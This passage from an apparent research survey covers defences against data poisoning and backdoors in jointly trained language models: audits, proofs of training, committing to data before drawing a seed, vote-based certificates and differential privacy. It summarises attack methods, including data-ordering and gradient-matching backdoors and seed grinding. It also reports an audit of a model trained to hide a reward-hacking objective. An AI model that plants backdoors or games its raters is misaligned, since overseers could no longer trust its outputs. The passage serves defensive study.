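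Encryption requires a lot of computation even at this scale. For CIFAR-10, preparing the gradients took 374 hours if the servers followed the protocol and 1,372 hours if the system had to withstand servers that didn't. Each trace then took less than four minutes on a fast local network. Nobody could train a 13-billion-parameter model this way today, but comparing the gradients without encryption would take far less computation.

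Tracing can begin only after somebody has noticed the backdoor. A rare trigger might not appear until the attack itself. Trigger inversion could produce an example of the misbehaviour earlier, if it finds the trigger.

### An audit with and without the data

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to score highly with the automated raters used in its training by exploiting their quirks. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

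The exercise is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the data and the weights each helped, because the successful teams had both. The training data also described the raters' quirks openly in made-up documents, so a search for the right words could find them. Clean-label poison would contain much less for such a search to find.

### Data that nobody else may read

Researchers have tried several ways to check data that its owners refuse to open to an audit. HOLMES, a 2023 protocol, lets parties run statistical tests on one another's data without revealing it. Such tests would expose a firm whose customer records had an impossible average age. But 250 poisoned documents among 65 million, even if each lay ten standard deviations from the average, would move that average by less than a third of its normal chance variation. Rose and colleagues likewise think such checks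 help against some poisoning attacks but cannot prevent them all.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, test each party's contribution on other parties' private data. Each party trains the current model on its own data and sends a central server only the change in the weights. The server averages a few of these changes at a time and sends the resulting models to other parties, who report which classes of their own data each model gets wrong. The server then gives less weight to changes that went into models with many reported errors.

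This audit can catch a backdoor that responds to something already in the other parties' data, but not one with an artificial trigger that appears in nobody's data. Zhao and colleagues exclude artificial triggers because an attacker can't alter the inputs that honest parties feed to the model. That reasoning doesn't hold if the finished spam filter reads mail from strangers.

Cerebro, a 2021 platform for encrypted joint training, has each party commit cryptographically to its data, so the party can't swap the data before a later audit. Nobody has to see the data unless something goes wrong. After all the parties had committed, but before training, an auditor could also use the commitments to inspect a random sample of each party's documents. If the sample contained 780,000 documents, the party would reveal 1.2% of its data, and the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of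 250 poisoned documents.

Secrecy also limits what an audit may report. UTrace identifies suspect parties but withholds the scores of individual examples, because those scores could reveal whether a person's record was in the data. The accused party therefore doesn't know which documents to explain or dispute, and the other parties don't know which ones to search for elsewhere.

### Records of where data came from

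Official advice relies heavily on record-keeping. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published guidance on AI data security with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They advise developers to use trusted sources, record where data came from and how it has changed, check its integrity with hashes, and sign changes digitally. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromise, but a supplier could sign such a certificate dishonestly or without knowing that the data was poisoned.

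The records become useful once an audit has found a poisoned document. If the contributor says it copied the text from the web, the other parties can use the recorded address and crawl time to look for the page in Common Crawl or another archive. A matching copy would support the claim that the contributor didn't alter the page, although the contributor might still have written the original page.

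## Guarantees that do not depend on finding the poison

An audit fails if the auditor overlooks the poison, but some protections work even if nobody recognises a poisoned document. The parties can verify what went into the training run, so that nobody can add to or rearrange the data afterwards. They can also train in a way that limits how much any one contribution can change the result.

### Proof of training data

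Suppose one of the four parties runs the computers. The others want to know that it trained on the agreed 260 billion tokens and nothing else. They could repeat the whole run, but that doubles the computation, and small differences in how chips do arithmetic usually make the second set of weights differ slightly from the first.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper check. The trainer hands over the code, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier retrains a few stretches between checkpoints and sees whether it lands close to the next one. To decide which stretches look suspicious, it uses the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen and then gradually forgets them. The score for an example $d$ at checkpoint $W$ is

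$$M(d,W)=\text{average error on held-back examples}-\text{error on } d$$

In an honest training run, the average score for each stretch of data is highest at the checkpoint right after that stretch. Applying the new tests to 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

On a model with 124 million parameters, the tests detected a record that spliced two runs together, a record with made-up checkpoints, and the omission of 5% of the data in a stretch of training. Extra data is harder to catch because the verifier can't score examples it doesn't know about. Retraining the affected stretch revealed added data when it amounted to 5% of the stretch and came from a different kind of source. Choi and colleagues concede that small additions escape detection and that the method therefore can't detect inserted backdoors. In the running example, 250 extra documents would be about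 one in a million. The method would probably catch a trainer who left out another party's data, but it would probably miss a few hundred documents added by the trainer.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that they carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. For training, the trainer commits to the data and the weights without disclosing them, then proves that the agreed algorithm, run on that data, produces those weights. The proof would fail if the trainer had used even one document outside the committed data.

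Proofs of training require a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as substantially harder than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer, because training takes so many steps and each depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and a training step of a large language model involves far more arithmetic. The paper concludes that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

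Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of an adapter and reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the adapter's size. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A laptop can check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues' method verifies a model's test score rather than its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tailor the model to the test. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will choose texts without it, so the proof can certify a high score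 for a backdoored model.

Even a complete proof of training would not show that the data was benign, but the commitments could still help later. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request calculations on committed data and weights after training. If a new trigger is discovered, parties who are not allowed to read each other's files could use a similar system to count the documents that contain it.

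### Committing to data before drawing the seed

What an attacker can prepare depends on what it knows when it hands in its data, so the parties should act in this order:

1. They publish the training code, including the filters and the rules for restarting a failed run.
2. Each party publishes a commitment to its data.
3. They draw the seed by a joint coin flip, in which each party supplies a secret random number.
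4. Training starts, and the trainer proves or the others check that it used the committed data and that seed.

Choi and colleagues instead propose deriving the seed from a hash of the whole data set combined with a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing one character of the data then reshuffles the entire data set, which makes it very hard for a trainer to invent a false data set that fits the finished weights. This method suits a single trainer better than four contributors. The last contributor to commit could keep changing a comma until it got a seed it liked, and the trainer could search for a seed in the same way by trying any of about 4.3 billion values for its number. A joint coin flip avoids both problems, and Goldwasser and colleagues list it among the remedies for backdoors planted through the random numbers.

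In the coin flip, a party that waits to see the others' numbers can refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the resulting seed. If the others continue without that number, the party has in effect chosen between two seeds. It is safer for them to exclude that party's data as well and draw a new seed.

If the seed were known before the data was submitted, a contributor would know the starting weights and could work out when each of its documents would be used in training. It could then rehearse an approximation of the real run, without the other parties' data. This matters most near the threshold at which a backdoor starts to work, where Pallakonda and colleagues got very different success rates from identical data. An attacker who knew the seed could keep adjusting its poisoned documents until a rehearsal gave one of the higher success rates.

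An attacker who controls the order of the training data can plant a backdoor without any poison. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker chooses which images go into each batch but alters no image or label. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of wrongly labelled images with the trigger would produce, then draws 300 random batches of clean images and uses the one whose gradient is closest. *Witches' Brew* also matches a gradient, but does so by altering images.

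On CIFAR-10, a flag-like pattern covering the whole image worked 91% of the time in the best case when the attacker could see the model's weights, and 68% when the attacker could not. Ordinary poisoning with the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. A pattern of white lines worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model.

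A contributor supplies a quarter of what goes into the batches but doesn't assemble them. If it knew the order in advance, it could decide which of its documents shared a batch and which came last. Nobody seems to have tested how much this weaker control would help an attacker. Drawing the seed after the commitments removes that control, as long as the check on training also covers the order. Otherwise, whoever runs the data pipeline could carry out the full attack. Shumailov and colleagues want developers to be able to show where the randomness used for their batches came from.

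The same order of moves hinders Mahloujifar and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker reacts to the other parties' data. It also hinders subliminal learning when the starting weights are random.

Keeping the training seed secret does not weaken attacks that work with almost any seed, such as gradient matching and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A contributor can run the public training algorithm with a dozen seeds of its own and submit poison that works with most of them.

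The procedure also assumes that the data exists before training starts. Choi and colleagues note that their procedure doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The parties could commit in advance to the tasks and the grading program, but not to the attempts, which the model produces during training.

### Voting among separately trained models

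In ordinary training, every example can affect every weight. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so adding or removing other examples doesn't move it. The system's answer is the majority vote of these models.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. Adding or removing one example changes one part of the data and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

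$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

examples, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Suppose 34 of 50 spam filters call an email spam and 16 don't. Nine corrupted filters could bring the vote to 25–25, so the answer survives nine added examples if ties count as spam and eight if they don't. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

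The guarantee does not require knowing how unpoisoned models would have classified an email. If the filters in use have a certificate of nine for that email, and the attacker added at most nine examples, then filters trained without those examples would have classified it the same way. This holds even if the email contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

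Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off. The last column gives the largest number of training images that can be added or removed while the system still provably classifies half of all test images correctly.

| Data set | Training images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
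| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The number of poisoned images the guarantee covers can never exceed half the number of models, but adding models leaves each with less data. Digits are so easy to learn that 50 images per model are enough. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls well below the roughly 90% that a single network reaches when trained on all the data, and the guarantee still covers only nine images, fewer than the 25 that Zeng and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

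*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the number of poisoned examples any learner can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and improving them further means finding models that learn from less data.

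This approach is unworkable for pre-training. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the parties would need at least 500 models, and the guarantee would hold only where practically all of them agreed. Each model would get 520 million tokens, which suits a model with 26 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

### One vote per party

Four parties can divide the data by contributor. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), each data owner trains a model on its own data. The system discards models that do badly on a shared test set and takes a vote among the rest. A corrupt owner controls only one vote, no matter how much poison it submits.

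In one comparison, 20 data owners trained a classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. When they pooled their data to train one model, a single corrupt owner planted a backdoor that worked on all 100 test images. When each owner trained a separate model and the models voted, the same attack never worked, even with nine corrupt owners. Accuracy was about 99% with both methods.

The guarantee is weaker on harder tasks. In a test on CIFAR-10, ten owners each adjusted the last layer of a pretrained image network, and their models voted on each answer. The vote was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on the pooled data and 54% for one owner's model alone. But the guaranteed accuracy fell to 51.9% with one corrupt owner and 39.8% with two. The guarantee also holds only if nobody has tampered with the pretrained network, because a backdoor there would reach every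 owner's model.

Four votes leave very little margin. If the three honest models agree, they outvote the corrupt one 3–1, but if they split 2–1, the corrupt party can side with the minority and force a tie. Suppose each honest model answers yes-or-no questions with a 10% error rate, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 72.9% of questions. Exactly two are right on another 24.3%, and the corrupt party can tie the vote on those. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which would make such splits rarer.

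The parties could require three votes for an answer and use a safe default, such as asking a person, when there is a tie. One corrupt party could then block answers, but it could never get one accepted unless at least two honest models also gave it.

Training separate models loses much of the benefit the parties wanted from pooling their data. In the running example, each party has 65 billion tokens, enough for a model with about 3.25 billion parameters instead of the 13 billion that the pooled data would support. Running four such models takes roughly as much computation as running the large one, but each is trained on only a quarter of the text. If only one firm has medical records, three of the four votes on a medical question come from models trained without them. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike.

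The scheme's guarantee also depends on how many parties are corrupt, not how many documents are poisoned. If all four parties copied the same poisoned web pages, all four models could have the backdoor, so a unanimous vote would not rule it out.

### Votes on generated text

Counting votes is harder when the models generate text, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and changing an early token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that no token changes, from validity, a guarantee that an attacker can't produce any of a set of harmful outputs. Validity is often easier to guarantee, because the attacker has to gather enough votes for one particular output.

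Their largest test used agents that choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a separate adapter on each part for a one-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid call. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in turn on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

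Guarantees were weaker for longer answers. With preference data split into 20 parts and nine changed examples, even the best method could guarantee an unchanged first token on only 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, it could guarantee about one token of an answer. The vote resisted a real attack much better than the guarantee implied. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers, the attack's success rate was as high as 49% against a single model but below 6% against the vote.

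These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 adapters use the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor already in that model could control every vote.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which researchers developed to keep models from revealing personal records, limits influence more gradually. During training, the program shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the total to obscure each example's contribution. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

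Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. An attacker who changes $k$ examples can do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ again. For clean data $D$ and poisoned data $D'$,

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid D')\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome}\mid D)$$

The outcome can be that the model has a particular backdoor. Unlike Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem, this guarantee sets a maximum on what an attacker can achieve, and it covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

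With 250 poisoned documents and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If honest training produced the backdoor once in a billion runs, poisoned training would produce it at most about 12 times in a billion. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds documents. At about 2,000, the bound allows a 50% chance of success, and a contributor has 65 million documents to work with. With $\varepsilon=1$, 250 documents give a factor of about $10^{108}$, so the bound provides no protection.

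Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data and the algorithm but not the noise the program will draw. In a joint project the noise comes from the seed, so the bound would fail if the parties published the seed before collecting the data.

Real language models have $\varepsilon$ values far above 0.01. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that had differential privacy throughout pre-training. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a small extra allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. For an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance under honest training, the bound on its probability is about 49% with ten poisoned sequences and exceeds 100% with eleven. Even this much privacy made the model much less capable. It answered 11% of general-knowledge questions correctly on TriviaQA,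 while a similar-sized model without privacy answered 40%, and its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The parties could apply the definition to whole contributions instead of single documents. With $\varepsilon=1$ for each party, a corrupt party could multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 2.7, however much poison it submitted. But the noise would then have to mask the effect of a quarter of the data. Chaudhari and colleagues show how to get this guarantee by adding noise to the vote counts. For $\varepsilon=1$, the typical noise in each count is nearly three votes, which is tolerable when hundreds of parties vote but makes the result useless when only four do.

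No published guarantee appears to protect large language model pre-training against even 250 poisoned documents. The bounds may be too pessimistic, however. Ma and colleagues attacked small private models and did less damage than the theory allows. Sinha and colleagues tested their model on about a million passages from its training data and found that it had memorised none of them, which suggests that rare text affects it less than it affects ordinary models. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training such a model with 250 poisoned documents and checking whether the backdoor works.
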